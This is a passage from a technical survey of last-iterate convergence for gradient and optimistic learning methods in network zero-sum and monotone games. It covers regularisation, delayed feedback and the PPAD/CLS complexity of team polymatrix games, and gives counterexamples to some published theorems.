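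### The experiment with three players

Kadan and Fu also ran OGA on the linear game where the average of gradient ascent converged while its last iterate diverged. Each of the three players chooses ten numbers. Kadan and Fu drew the entries of the three 10-by-10 coefficient matrices at random between 0 and 1, and the starting strategies between −1 and 1. They kept the step of gradient ascent at 0.003 so that the curves for its average and last iterate would fit on one plot. For OGA they chose a step of 0.05, which gave the fastest convergence. In the single run they show, the last iterate of OGA approached the equilibrium.

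A rough calculation explains the choice of step sizes. The coefficients average 1/2, so *H* is approximately half the matrix of the small three-player example, with each entry repeated over a 10-by-10 block. That makes ρ about 10 × √3/2, or 8.7. Theorem 2 would give a step size of about 0.058, and OGA would diverge above about 0.067. With a step size of 0.003, even the fastest-growing component of gradient ascent needs about 1,000 steps to double its squared distance.

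Under OGA the average iterate converged faster than the last iterate, even though the theorem guarantees that the last iterate converges exponentially. A component with a small *s* = ηθ circles the equilibrium in about 2π/*s* steps but takes on the order of 1/*s*² steps to shrink noticeably, so averaging cancels the circular motion long before it dies out. In a longer run the last iterate must become more accurate than the average, whose error falls only like 1/*T*.

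Kadan and Fu also report that the convergence was "not quite linear" on their logarithmic plot. This is probably because the 30 coordinates contain 15 different frequencies. The fast components disappear first, and the slowest one determines the final slope. *Last iterate convergence in network zero-sum games* (Kadan, 2020) extends the exponential result for linear payoffs to the extragradient method.

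### Rates that hold for every monotone game

Any guarantee on the distance to equilibrium must depend on ω, because a component with a tiny frequency hardly moves. But such a component also gives the players hardly any incentive to change, so it is more sensible to measure how much they could still gain by changing strategy.

Consider the size of the gradient. For small *s*, extragradient and OGA both multiply the squared size of a component by about 1 − *s*² per step. After *T* steps, a component that started with size 1 therefore contributes a gradient of about

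$$\theta\, e^{-\eta^2\theta^2T/2}.$$

This is largest at θ = 1/(η√*T*), where it equals about 0.61/(η√*T*). Components with higher frequencies have already decayed, and those with lower frequencies contributed little from the start. So for every number of steps *T* there is a linear game in which the remaining incentive is of order 1/√*T*.

Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng (2022), in *Tight Last-Iterate Convergence of the Extragradient and the Optimistic Gradient Descent-Ascent Algorithm*, proved that both methods converge at a rate of order 1/√*T* or faster with a constant step size in every monotone game with smooth payoffs, including games with limits on the strategies. They measured convergence by a gap function, which for concave payoffs is at least as large as the total gain the players could make by switching to best replies. Golowich and colleagues had already shown that neither method can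 guarantee a faster order, even in two-player linear games.

Limits on the strategies made the proof difficult. At an equilibrium on the boundary, the gradient can be large and point outwards, so its length is a poor measure of progress. The gap function can also increase from one step to the next. Cai, Oikonomou and Zheng instead measured the length of the part of the gradient that still points in a permitted direction, and showed that it never increases under extragradient. They found their first proof by computer, as an identity between polynomials of degree 8 in 27 variables, and later simplified it.

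Other gradient methods are faster. *Anchoring* adds a pull towards the starting point at every step, with a weight that shrinks roughly like 1/*t*. The pull damps the rotation when the players are far from equilibrium and fades as they get closer. *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Learning in Monotone Games* (Cai and Zheng, 2023) combines anchoring with optimism and gets a last-iterate rate of order 1/*T* in monotone games with any number of players, which is the best order possible for a method that uses only gradients. Its rule also keeps a player's regret within the usual order √*T* if the others stop cooperating. For exact gradients, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) likewise gives exponential rates that depend on the game, and a rate of 1/*T* for smooth monotone games in general.

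### Optimism with probabilities can be arbitrarily slow

Optimistic multiplicative weights, which bases each player's probabilities on total past payoffs, seems the natural choice for a game with finitely many actions because its average converges quickly. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that its last iterate also converges in a two-player zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium if the step size is small enough, but they gave no rate.

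No convergence rate covers all games of a given size. *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms* (Cai, Farina and colleagues, 2024) proves this with a game in which each player has two actions. One player can take a safe action and lose about 1/2, or gamble and lose 0 or 1 depending on the opponent's choice. If this player takes the safe action, the opponent's payoffs from its two choices differ by only a small number δ. At equilibrium, the player gambles with probability about δ.

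Starting from even odds, the opponent quickly learns to punish the gamble, and the player settles on the safe action. The opponent then drifts back towards its other choice, but slowly, because it gains only δ per round from doing so. Meanwhile, the player's accumulated record in favour of the safe action keeps growing. Because of that record, the player keeps choosing the safe action even after the opponent passes the point where the gamble becomes better, and play overshoots the equilibrium. After about 1/δ rounds, the players are still a constant distance from equilibrium, measured by what they could gain by deviating, and δ can be arbitrarily small. In simulations, the probability of the safe action came within e⁻⁵⁰ of 1, which required computing with 1,000 digits.

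OGA with bounded strategies doesn't have this problem. When a step would take a player out of the permitted range, the player moves to the nearest permitted point and keeps no record of the excess, so it can reverse direction as soon as its incentives reverse.

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) showed in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that if an equilibrium is unique and uses every action, convergence is exponential, but the exponent shrinks like *e*^(−1/δ), where δ is now the smallest probability in the equilibrium. They also proved that this dependence is the best possible. If we take the formula at face value, lowering the smallest probability from 10% to 5% multiplies the number of steps by about 22,000.

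The contrast between ordinary and optimistic learning also holds for networks with finitely many actions. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) provide the evidence in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*. In a harmonic game, each player has a fixed positive weight, and there is an equilibrium using every action such that the players' weighted gains from moving towards it always sum to zero. The swap identity shows that every zero-sum polymatrix game with an equilibrium that uses every action is harmonic, with equal weights. At such an equilibrium *y*, every player is indifferent between its actions, so the sum of *p*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ, *y*₋ᵢ) is zero for every *x*. By the identity, the sum of *p*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ, *x*₋ᵢ) is also zero.

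They proved that a family of optimistic rules, including optimistic multiplicative weights, converges exponentially fast in harmonic games. Without optimism, the same rules move away exponentially fast from equilibria that give every action positive probability, at least in the polymatrix case. Their test game is a cycle of three matching-pennies games with unequal weights, which make it neither zero-sum nor monotone.

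The theorem's exponent depends on the game and the starting point, so the theorem doesn't rule out arbitrarily slow convergence. The proof also requires steps at least 880 times smaller than a bound set by the payoffs. The theorem doesn't cover the security game with one evader and two inspectors, where the evader never uses inspector A's exits at equilibrium.

### Playing the average

In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, Cai and colleagues avoid the analysis of spirals altogether. Their reduction, called A2L, makes players use the average as their actual strategy. The difficulty is that learning algorithms need to see payoffs against the individual strategies, which nobody plays any more. At each step *t*, every player does the following:

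1. It gets a strategy *x*ᵗ from a learning algorithm that runs in the background.
2. It plays the average of *x*¹, …, *x*ᵗ, and observes the vector *ū*ᵗ of payoffs that its actions would earn against the other players' averages.
3. It computes *u*ᵗ = *t* *ū*ᵗ − (*u*¹ + … + *u*ᵗ⁻¹) and passes *u*ᵗ to the background algorithm.

If payoffs are linear in the neighbours' strategies, *ū*ᵗ is the average of the payoff vectors against the neighbours' individual background strategies. The third step therefore recovers exactly the payoff vector the background algorithm would have received if everyone had played *x*ᵗ. For example, suppose a neighbour's background strategies are 1 and then 0, and a player's payoff slope equals the neighbour's strategy. The neighbour plays the averages, 1 and then 1/2, so the player observes slopes of 1 and 1/2 and recovers 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0, the slope against the neighbour's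 second background strategy.

When A2L runs optimistic multiplicative weights in the background, the earlier bound on the total gain at the average strategies becomes a bound for the strategies the players actually use. For a fixed number of players, it has order log *d*/*T*, where *d* is the largest number of actions. The bound for Cai and Zheng's rule has the same dependence on *T* but grows like a power of *d*. The A2L bound also holds at every step, whereas running any algorithm for *T* − 1 steps and then playing the average once would give a bound only at step *T*.

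The players have to cooperate, because if one doesn't play its average, the others recover the wrong gradients. Cai and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which each player tracks its own regret and switches to a standard algorithm if the regret grows faster than A2L's bound.

The reduction converges more slowly if players see only the payoff of the action they took, because they must keep playing each average for a block of rounds to estimate the payoffs of their other actions. The blocks grow like *t*⁴, so the first *t* blocks take about *t*⁵ rounds, and an error of order 1/*t* after *t* blocks is of order *T*^(−1/5) after *T* rounds. For two players who cannot communicate or see each other's actions, *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026) gives *T*^(−1/4) as the best possible rate.

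The recovery step depends on linearity. If the player's slope were the square of the neighbour's number, the player would see 1 and then 1/4, and would recover −1/2 instead of 0. Cai and colleagues therefore assume linear payoffs, though the recovery also works whenever the gradients are linear in the strategies, as in Kadan and Fu's quadratic test game. The gradients of a neural network's payoff are not linear in its weights, and the network in use would again be an average of earlier ones.

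## Strongly concave payoffs: exponential convergence and the conditions it needs

In a linear game, every gradient step lands slightly outside the circle the players are on, and nothing pulls them back. Curved payoffs supply a pull. Subtract μ*x*ᵢ²/2 from each payoff in the three-player example, and the eigenvalues of *H* move from 0 and ±*i*√3 to −μ and −μ ± *i*√3. Gradient ascent then multiplies the squared size of a component with frequency θ by

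$$(1-\eta\mu)^2+\eta^2\theta^2$$

at every step. The pull is proportional to η and the overshoot to η², so the pull wins if the step is small enough.

### The contraction argument

Kadan and Fu require each player's total payoff *p*ᵢ to be α-strongly concave in the player's own strategy, so that it lies below each of its tangents by at least α/2 times the squared distance. Write *F*(*x*) for all the players' payoff gradients stacked into one vector. As shown earlier, a network zero-sum game with such payoffs is strongly monotone:

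$$\langle F(x)-F(y),\,x-y\rangle \le -\alpha\lVert x-y\rVert^2.$$

The game therefore has at most one equilibrium. When strategies are unconstrained, *F* is zero at every equilibrium, so any two equilibria *x* and *y* satisfy 0 ≤ −α‖*x* − *y*‖², which implies *x* = *y*.

The overshoot needs a limit as well. Suppose the gradients are smooth, meaning that ‖*F*(*x*) − *F*(*y*)‖ ≤ *L*‖*x* − *y*‖ for some constant *L*. Let *x*\* be the equilibrium. One step of gradient ascent from *x* gives

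$$\begin{aligned}
\lVert x+\eta F(x)-x^*\rVert^2 &= \lVert x-x^*\rVert^2+2\eta\langle F(x)-F(x^*),x-x^*\rangle+\eta^2\lVert F(x)-F(x^*)\rVert^2\\
&\le (1-2\eta\alpha+\eta^2L^2)\,\lVert x-x^*\rVert^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The factor is below 1 for every step size η under 2α/*L*², so the squared distance shrinks exponentially. The factor is smallest at η = α/*L*², where it equals 1 − α²/*L*².

The same calculation works for any two points, so the step brings every pair of profiles closer together. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, it has a fixed point, which is an equilibrium. Kadan and Fu assume that an equilibrium exists because a game with unbounded strategy sets may not have one, but strong concavity and smoothness together guarantee that one does.

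Gradient ascent does not need strong monotonicity to converge. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Learning in Co-coercive Games* (2026) studies co-coercive games, a class between strongly monotone and monotone games. In these games the pull towards equilibrium is at least proportional to the squared length of the change in the gradient, so no pull is needed in a direction where the gradient never changes. Linear network zero-sum games are not co-coercive, because their gradients change but there is no pull towards equilibrium.

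Smoothness can be relaxed too. The gradient of −*x*²/2 − *x*⁴ changes faster as *x* grows, so no constant *L* works everywhere. *Next-Generation Iterative Algorithms for Large-Scale Min-Max Optimization* (2025) replaces *L* with *L*₀ + *L*₁‖*F*(*x*)‖, which grows with the size of the gradient, and proves that the extragradient method still converges exponentially in strongly monotone problems if it takes shorter steps where gradients are large.

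### What Kadan and Fu prove for smooth payoffs

Theorem 3 of Kadan and Fu concerns gradient ascent in a game with *n* players whose payoffs are α-strongly concave and β-smooth. If every player starts within *r* of its equilibrium strategy and the step is η = α/(2*n*β²), then

$$\sum_i\lVert x_i^t-x_i^*\rVert^2\le\Big(1-\frac{\alpha^2}{4n\beta^2}\Big)^t nr^2.$$

Theorem 4 is the counterpart for optimistic gradient ascent, with the step η = 1/(2*n*β):

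$$\sum_i\lVert x_i^{t+1}-x_i^*\rVert^2\le\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{4n\beta}\Big)^t 2(n+1)r^2.$$

The important difference is that α is squared in the first bound. Gradient ascent needs steps small enough for a weak pull toward the equilibrium to outweigh the overshoot, while optimistic ascent hardly overshoots.

Their proofs apply strong concavity directly and use the swap identity as in the proof that the game is monotone. A single player's payoff from playing an equilibrium strategy against neighbours who are not at equilibrium has no bound in general. Summed over all players, however, the identity expresses these payoffs in terms of those each player gets by deviating alone from the equilibrium, which strong concavity bounds. This leaves −α‖*x* − *x*\*‖², the same pull toward equilibrium as in the contraction argument.

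### Twenty players for whom Theorem 3 fails

Kadan and Fu define the smoothness constant β for the payoff on a link, but their printed condition subtracts the gradient of the player's whole payoff *p*ᵢ from the gradient of the link payoff *p*ᵢⱼ. This is presumably a slip, since the two gradients differ even at the same point if the player has other links. One correction is to use *p*ᵢⱼ in both places, and another is to use *p*ᵢ in both places and change one neighbour's strategy at a time.

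Neither version makes the theorem true. Take 20 players with one number each, a link between every two of them, and

$$p_{ij}(x_i,x_j)=-\tfrac{1}{38}x_i^2+c_{ij}x_ix_j+\tfrac{1}{38}x_j^2,$$

where *c*ᵢⱼ is 1 if *i* comes before *j* and −1 otherwise. Every link is zero-sum. A player has 19 links, so its total payoff contains −*x*ᵢ²/2 and α = 1. A change in one neighbour's number changes the player's gradient by exactly as much, so β = 1 under either correction. Theorem 3 then prescribes a step of 1/40 and guarantees that the squared distance falls by at least 1/80 per step, apart from the constant in front.

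The interaction matrix is −*I* + *C*, where *C* holds the numbers *c*ᵢⱼ. The eigenvectors of *C* have the form (1, *z*, *z*², …, *z*¹⁹) with *z*²⁰ = −1. Summing the geometric series gives the eigenvalue (1 + *z*)/(1 − *z*). The largest in modulus is *i* cot(π/40), with a frequency of about 12.7. For that component, gradient ascent multiplies the squared size by

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{40}\right)^2+\left(\tfrac{12.7}{40}\right)^2\approx 1.05.$$

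The players move away from the equilibrium, with the squared distance growing by about 5% per step. The same construction, with the squared terms scaled so that α stays 1, already diverges with ten players. With a smaller constant in the step size, divergence would still occur, but only with more players, because the top frequency grows like 2*n*/π and so the largest safe step shrinks like 1/*n*².

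Twenty weak influences can add up to a strong one, and a constant for a single neighbour misses this. The theorem becomes correct if β limits the change in a player's whole gradient when the entire profile changes:

$$\lVert\nabla_{x_i}p_i(x)-\nabla_{x_i}p_i(y)\rVert\le\beta\lVert x-y\rVert.$$

Adding the squares over *n* players gives *L*² ≤ *n*β². Replacing *L*² with this bound in the contraction argument's step α/*L*² gives α/(*n*β²), which is twice the step α/(2*n*β²). With the smaller step, each iteration multiplies the squared distance by at most 1 − 3α²/(4*n*β²), which is better than the printed rate. In the test game β is now √20, the step is 1/800, and the fastest component loses about 0.2% of its squared size per step. If β applies to single links instead, a step of α/(4*n*²β²) is safe.

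Optimistic ascent converges in this game at its prescribed step size, which is also 1/40. The squared size of its slowest component shrinks by nearly 5% per iteration, compared with about 0.6% for gradient ascent at its best step size, so gradient ascent needs roughly eight times as many iterations.

But Theorem 4 needs the same repair if β is measured on single links. Give each of the 20 players a point in the plane instead of a number, and let

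$$p_{ij}(x_i,x_j)=-\tfrac12\lVert x_i\rVert^2+x_i^{\top}Jx_j+\tfrac12\lVert x_j\rVert^2,$$

where *J* is a quarter turn. Each link has β = 1, so the step is again 1/40. When all players hold the same point, however, the pulls from 19 links add up to 19, and so do the turns. Optimistic ascent overshoots, and in the long run the squared distance grows by about 6% per step. With β measured on the whole payoff, the step is about 19 times smaller and the players converge.

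### Lipschitz payoffs and a known horizon

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the smoothness assumption with a constant bound *G* on the size of each player's gradient (Kadan and Fu call it *L*). Without smoothness, the gradient can change almost abruptly. With the payoff −*x*²/2 − |*x*|, for example, the slope jumps from 1 to −1 at *x* = 0, where the payoff is highest. Steps of a fixed size end up moving back and forth across this optimum, so the step size has to shrink.

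For gradient ascent with step η*ₛ* at time *s*, Theorem 5 states that

$$\sum_i\lVert x_i^t-x_i^*\rVert^2\le nG^2\sum_{s=1}^{t}\eta_s^2+nr^2\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-\eta_s\alpha).$$

The first term measures the overshoot from all steps so far, and the second measures how much of the initial distance is left. Theorem 6 gives a similar bound for optimistic ascent, with 4η*ₛ*η*ₛ*₋₁ in place of η*ₛ*² and the sum of two successive steps in the product.

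Kadan and Fu use a constant step size of *T*^−(0.5+ε) over *T* rounds, where ε lies between 0 and 0.5. The first term is then *nG*²*T*^−2ε, and the second is about *nr*² exp(−α*T*^(0.5−ε)). Both go to zero as *T* grows, but the players must know *T* in advance.

Neither theorem, as stated, applies to any game, because no game satisfies all its conditions. Strong concavity implies that gradients at two points differ by at least α times the distance between the points. Both theorems allow strategies to be any real numbers, so gradients must become arbitrarily large, which the other conditions rule out.

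A bounded strategy set fixes this, provided that a player who leaves it moves to the nearest permitted point. This projection never increases the distance to an equilibrium, because the equilibrium is also a permitted point, so the rest of the argument still holds. Kadan's thesis also shows that strong concavity is unnecessary if gradients are bounded and players use optimistic mirror descent, a family of methods that includes optimistic ascent. Under these conditions, the last iterate converges in every monotone game.

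The players don't need to know the horizon either. Let the step at time *t* be 1/(α*t*), and write *D*ₜ for the squared distance. The contraction argument gives

$$D_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac{2}{t}\Big)D_t+\frac{nG^2}{\alpha^2t^2},$$

and by induction *D*ₜ is at most 2*nG*²/(α²*t*) from the second step on. With three players, *G* = α = *r* = 1 and 10,000 steps, this bound is 0.0006. Theorem 5 with ε = 1/4 gives 0.03.

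Shrinking steps also handle noise, which matters in training neural networks because gradients are estimated from small batches of data. According to *Doubly Optimal No-Regret Online Learning in Strongly Monotone Games with Bandit Feedback* (2021), Zhou and colleagues proved that in strongly monotone games, steps along noisy gradients shrink the expected squared distance to the equilibrium at the rate 1/*T*, and that this rate is optimal. *Heavy-Tailed and Long-Range Dependent Noise in Stochastic Approximation* (2026) analyses gradient ascent in the same games when the gradient errors are occasionally very large and stay correlated over long periods.

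### The experiments, from 3 to 100 players

Kadan and Fu tested the smooth case on their quadratic game, in which three players each choose ten numbers. They used a step of 0.005 for both methods and drew the random coefficients from the same distribution as in their linear game. This time gradient ascent converged too, in both its last iterate and its average. The squared distance to the equilibrium fell along a nearly straight line on the logarithmic plot, and the paths were more direct than in the linear game.

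In this game α = 2, and the highest frequency is about 8.7, as in the linear game. Gradient ascent should therefore converge for step sizes below about 0.05, and at 0.005 the squared distance to the equilibrium should fall by roughly 2% per step.

They then raised the number of players from 3 to 100, kept the step at 0.001 and counted the steps until the total squared distance fell below 0.00001, averaging ten runs for each number. Gradient ascent needed more steps as the number of players grew, while the count for optimistic ascent levelled off. Since the bound in Theorem 4 gets worse in proportion to *n*, they suggest that it may not be tight and leave the question open.

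The experiment can't settle it, because adding players also adds curvature. With *n* players, each payoff contains −(*n* − 1)‖*x*ᵢ‖²/2, so α rises from 2 to 99. The frequencies grow about as fast:

| Players | α | Top frequency (estimate) | *L*/α | Best step for gradient ascent, α/*L*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8.7 | 4.4 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 99 | 318 | 3.4 | 0.0009 |

The ratio *L*/α determines how many steps a well-tuned method needs. It is slightly lower for 100 players than for three, so the large game is no harder by this measure, and it isn't surprising that optimistic ascent levels off. For gradient ascent, the fixed step of 0.001 is far too small with three players and too large with 100. With 100 players, the fastest-rotating component retains 91% of its squared size per step under gradient ascent, whereas a component that barely rotates retains 81%. Optimistic ascent retains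 only 71% of the fastest-rotating component. A fairer test would hold α constant, as the game with 20 players does, and tune the step for each number of players.

### Adding the curvature on purpose

If a game lacks strong concavity, the players can add it with a regulariser, an extra term in a player's payoff that depends only on that player's own strategy. For example, adding −(μ/2)‖*x*ᵢ‖² makes any concave payoff μ-strongly concave. As with weight decay, the game remains a network zero-sum game.

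In the three-player linear example, regularising with μ = 0.1 is enough to make gradient ascent converge. At the best step size, 0.033, the squared distance to the equilibrium falls by 0.33% per step. However, the players reach the equilibrium of the regularised game, which need not be an equilibrium of the original. In this example it is one, because the regulariser selects the origin from the original game's line of equilibria. In the variant where player 1 gains an extra *x*₁ and player 2 loses it, the original game has no equilibrium, but the regularised game has one at a distance of about 0.58/μ from the origin, which grows without bound as μ approaches zero.

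With bounded strategies the error is easy to control. Suppose no strategy is longer than *R*, and let *x* be the equilibrium of the regularised game. No player gains there by switching, once we count the penalty, so

$$p_i(x_i',x_{-i})-p_i(x)\le\tfrac{\mu}{2}\left(\lVert x_i'\rVert^2-\lVert x_i\rVert^2\right)\le\tfrac{\mu R^2}{2}.$$

To keep every player's possible gain in the original game below ε, we can set μ to about ε/*R*², allowing half of the error ε to come from the regulariser and half from stopping early. Up to a logarithmic factor, gradient ascent then needs on the order of 1/ε² steps and optimistic ascent on the order of 1/ε. Without a regulariser, the guarantee for optimistic ascent is on the order of 1/ε² steps. With one, however, the players have to choose the accuracy in advance, and running longer doesn't improve the result.

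### Entropy, and payoffs that arrive late

For games with finitely many actions, the usual regulariser is entropy, which is largest when a player gives every action the same probability. Player *i*'s payoff increases by τ times the entropy of its strategy, where τ is the temperature. The equilibrium of the new game is a quantal response equilibrium, in which each player chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(payoff/τ), so better actions are more likely but every action has positive probability. Ma (2026) proves in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* that a zero-sum polymatrix game has exactly one such equilibrium at any positive temperature, even if it has many Nash equilibria.

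In the chain of matching-pennies games where *a* can only show heads, *c* always shows heads at a Nash equilibrium and *b* shows tails at least half the time. In the quantal response equilibrium at τ = 0.1, *c* shows heads 99% of the time and *b* shows tails 61%. If the original game were played with these strategies, *b* could gain 0.018 by switching to always showing tails, and *c* could gain 0.005 by switching to always showing heads. As τ shrinks, *b* approaches showing heads and tails equally often, which is the most random of its equilibrium strategies.

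In general, a player can gain at most τ log *S* by deviating from the quantal response equilibrium, where *S* is the largest number of actions any player has. For the chain, this bound is 0.069. Ao, Cen and Chi (2022), in *Asynchronous Gradient Play in Zero-Sum Multi-agent Games*, use the bound to turn an algorithm for quantal response equilibria into one for approximate Nash equilibria by setting τ = ε/(2 log *S*).

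Their algorithm is optimistic multiplicative weights with one change. A player's new probability for action *k* is proportional to

$$\pi_i(k)^{1-\eta\tau}\,\exp(\eta\,u_k),$$

where π*ᵢ*(*k*) is the old probability and *u*ₖ is the payoff of action *k* against a prediction of what the neighbours will do next. The exponent makes old payoffs fade by the factor 1 − ητ per step, which removes the long records that can make the unmodified method arbitrarily slow.

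Ao and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the last iterate and the quantal response equilibrium is multiplied by at most 1 − ητ at each step, where η is the step size and τ is the temperature. At low temperatures, η may be as large as 1/(4*dA*), where *d* is the largest number of links any player has and *A* is the largest payoff on a link. Reaching a strategy profile where no player can gain more than ε by deviating takes on the order of *dA*/ε steps, ignoring logarithms. The number of players enters only through a logarithm, so a large but sparse network needs only slightly more steps than a small one.

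Those logarithms can add many steps. In the security game, *d* is 2, *A* is 1 and the evader has five exits. For ε = 0.01, the temperature is 0.0031 and the bound guarantees success after about 37,000 steps. The A2L reduction of Cai and colleagues needs only 1,361 steps and no regulariser, as long as every player plays its average.

Ao and colleagues mainly studied payoffs that arrive late, for example because of slow communication. A player then predicts its neighbours' next move from old information. With random delays, the method still converges exponentially if long delays are rare enough. However, the step size must be proportional to τ, which is small, so the number of steps rises from order 1/ε to order 1/ε².

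If the delay is a known constant γ, the players can do better with two step sizes. They use a small η for the main update and a larger one, roughly (γ + 1)η, for the prediction, so that the prediction covers the rounds whose feedback hasn't arrived yet. This restores the order 1/ε.

| Feedback | Step sizes | Steps needed, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | One | *dA*/ε |
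| Random delay of at most γ | One | *d*²*A*²(γ + 1)²/ε² |
| Constant, known delay γ | Two | *dA*(γ + 1)²/ε |
| Arbitrary order, delay at most γ | Two | *nd*³*A*³(γ + 1)^2.5/ε³ |

In the last row, an adversary may scramble the order in which payoffs arrive, provided each arrives once. The count in that row is for the best profile reached during the run. The last iterate also converges, but with no guaranteed rate.

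They tested both versions on random games with ten players, ten actions each, payoffs between −1 and 1, and τ = 0.1. With a single step size, random delays of up to 10 rounds slowed convergence but left it exponential. Two step sizes worked better than one when the delay was a constant 50 rounds, and also when payoffs arrived out of order and up to 25 rounds late. The prediction step that the theory recommends came close to the best of those they tried. All the experiments measured the distance to the quantal response equilibrium, which at τ = 0.1 and ten actions guarantees only that no player can gain more than 0.23 in the original game by changing strategy alone.

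## What happens when links cooperate, payoffs join three players or the game has states

The guarantees so far require that payoffs total zero, that they split over links, and that the game stay the same from round to round. Computer scientists have removed these conditions one at a time and asked how hard finding an equilibrium becomes. Most of the answers are stated in terms of two classes of problems, PPAD and CLS.

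### Searches that must succeed but may take too long

Complexity theory calls a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, and checking a proposed one is quick, so any difficulty is in finding one.

PPAD contains the problems that we can translate into finding the other end of a path on a certain kind of map, as *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) explains. The map has one-way roads, and every junction has at most one road in and one road out, so it consists of separate paths and loops. If we know one end of a path, there must be another. A short program gives the roads at any junction, but the map can have exponentially many junctions, so following the path may take far too long. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with arbitrary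 payoffs is PPAD-complete, which means that it is in PPAD and at least as hard as every other problem there.

Other search problems always have a solution because improvement cannot go on forever. If all players share one payoff, they can change their actions one at a time to raise it until no player can raise it further alone. The result is an equilibrium, though reaching it may take exponentially many changes. PLS is the class of such problems. CLS, short for continuous local search, contains the problems that belong to both PPAD and PLS. A typical CLS problem is to find a point in a box where gradient descent on a smooth function stops.

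Nobody has proved that PPAD or CLS contains intractable problems, but Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries*, cite results that derive the hardness of both classes from cryptographic assumptions. Since CLS is part of PPAD, a fast algorithm for all of PPAD would also solve everything in CLS, so PPAD-hardness is stronger evidence of difficulty than CLS-hardness.

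How hard it is to find an equilibrium also depends on the required accuracy ε, the most that any player can still gain by deviating. Some hardness results hold only when ε is exponentially small. They rule out algorithms whose running time grows polynomially with the number of correct digits, but an algorithm that takes 1/ε² steps may still exist. If a problem is hard even when ε is one over a polynomial in the game's size, the 1/ε² algorithm is ruled out too.

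### One cooperative link

Take the three-player example with one number each and reverse a single sign, so that players 2 and 3 both want *x*₂*x*₃ to rise:

$$p_1=x_1x_2+x_1x_3,\qquad p_2=-x_1x_2+x_2x_3,\qquad p_3=-x_1x_3+x_2x_3.$$

Each payoff is still linear in the player's own number, so the game is still concave. The link between players 2 and 3 is now a coordination edge, and its two cross-derivatives are equal instead of opposite. The characteristic polynomial of the interaction matrix becomes

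$$\lambda^3+\lambda+2=(\lambda+1)(\lambda^2-\lambda+2),$$

so two of the eigenvalues are 1/2 ± *i*√7/2.

The only equilibrium is the origin, and the positive real part pushes the players away from it. With η = 0.1, gradient ascent multiplies the squared size of this component by 1.12 per step, compared with 1.03 when all links were zero-sum. Optimistic ascent can converge only when the positive real part is below about 15% of the imaginary part. Here the ratio is 38%, so it moves away from the origin at every step size.

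Making each payoff more concave in the player's own strategy can restore convergence when links cooperate. Subtracting μ*x*ᵢ²/2 from each payoff shifts all the eigenvalues by −μ, so gradient ascent with small steps converges again once μ exceeds 1/2.

If the three numbers are biases between −1 and 1, the game has two more equilibria, (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1). In both, player 1 earns 2 and the other two players are indifferent. The point halfway between (1, 1, 1) and the origin is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would gain by raising its bias to 1. The set of equilibria is therefore not convex and cannot be the solution set of a linear program.

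### Counting the teams

Finding an equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete when the links are unrestricted. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the problem remains PPAD-complete for some constant approximation error ε, even if each player has two actions and at most three neighbours.

Cai and Daskalakis showed in 2011 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete when every link is either zero-sum or a coordination edge, even if the players form three teams with coordination edges inside each team and zero-sum links between teams. With two teams and no links inside either, the game reduces to a two-player zero-sum game. The case of two teams with internal links stayed open for more than a decade.

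Hollender and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium in a polymatrix game between two teams is CLS-hard, even if only one team has links between its own members. They start from the CLS-complete problem of finding a point in a box where gradient descent on a quadratic function stops. The function may contain squares such as *qx*². A player's expected payoff cannot contain the square of its own probability, so the team needs a second player whose probability *x*′ equals *x*, and the product *qxx*′ replaces the square.

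An opponent enforces the copying. For each pair, the team's cost includes

$$T\,\big(x'-(1-2\delta)x-\delta\big)\big(y-\tfrac12\big),$$

which the team wants to lower and the opponent, who chooses *y* between 0 and 1, wants to raise. *T* is large and δ is tiny. If *y* were 1, this term would drive *x*′ down to 0, and the opponent would then prefer *y* = 0. If *y* were 0, *x*′ would rise to 1, and the opponent would prefer *y* = 1. At an equilibrium *y* therefore lies strictly between 0 and 1, which means that the opponent is indifferent and the first bracket is zero. So *x*′ almost equals *x*.

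The same term also restores the correct slope. The square has slope 2*qx*, but the product's slope in *x* is only *qx*′. For *x*′ to rest, *T*(*y* − 1/2) must equal −*qx*. This quantity enters the slope in *x* with the opposite sign, which adds the missing *qx*. Every equilibrium of the game therefore gives a resting point of the original function.

If the opponents have no links among themselves, the problem also belongs to CLS, so it is CLS-complete. Once the team's strategies are fixed, each opponent plays a best reply. We can therefore replace opponent *j* by a number γⱼ that must be at least the payoff of each of its actions, like *w*ᵢ in the linear program for polymatrix games. The team then minimises one quadratic function under linear constraints, and the multipliers on those constraints are the opponents' equilibrium strategies. Projected gradient descent on this function reaches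 an ε-approximate equilibrium in time of order 1/ε² times a power of the game's size.

*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) proved that computing an approximate Nash equilibrium is CLS-complete even for two teammates against one adversary.

Hollender and colleagues left open what happens when the opponents also interact. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, June 2026) shows that with links inside both teams, finding an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, even with two players on each team and ε shrinking only as an inverse polynomial in the game's size. These games are therefore as hard to solve as general ones, although they have only two opposed objectives.

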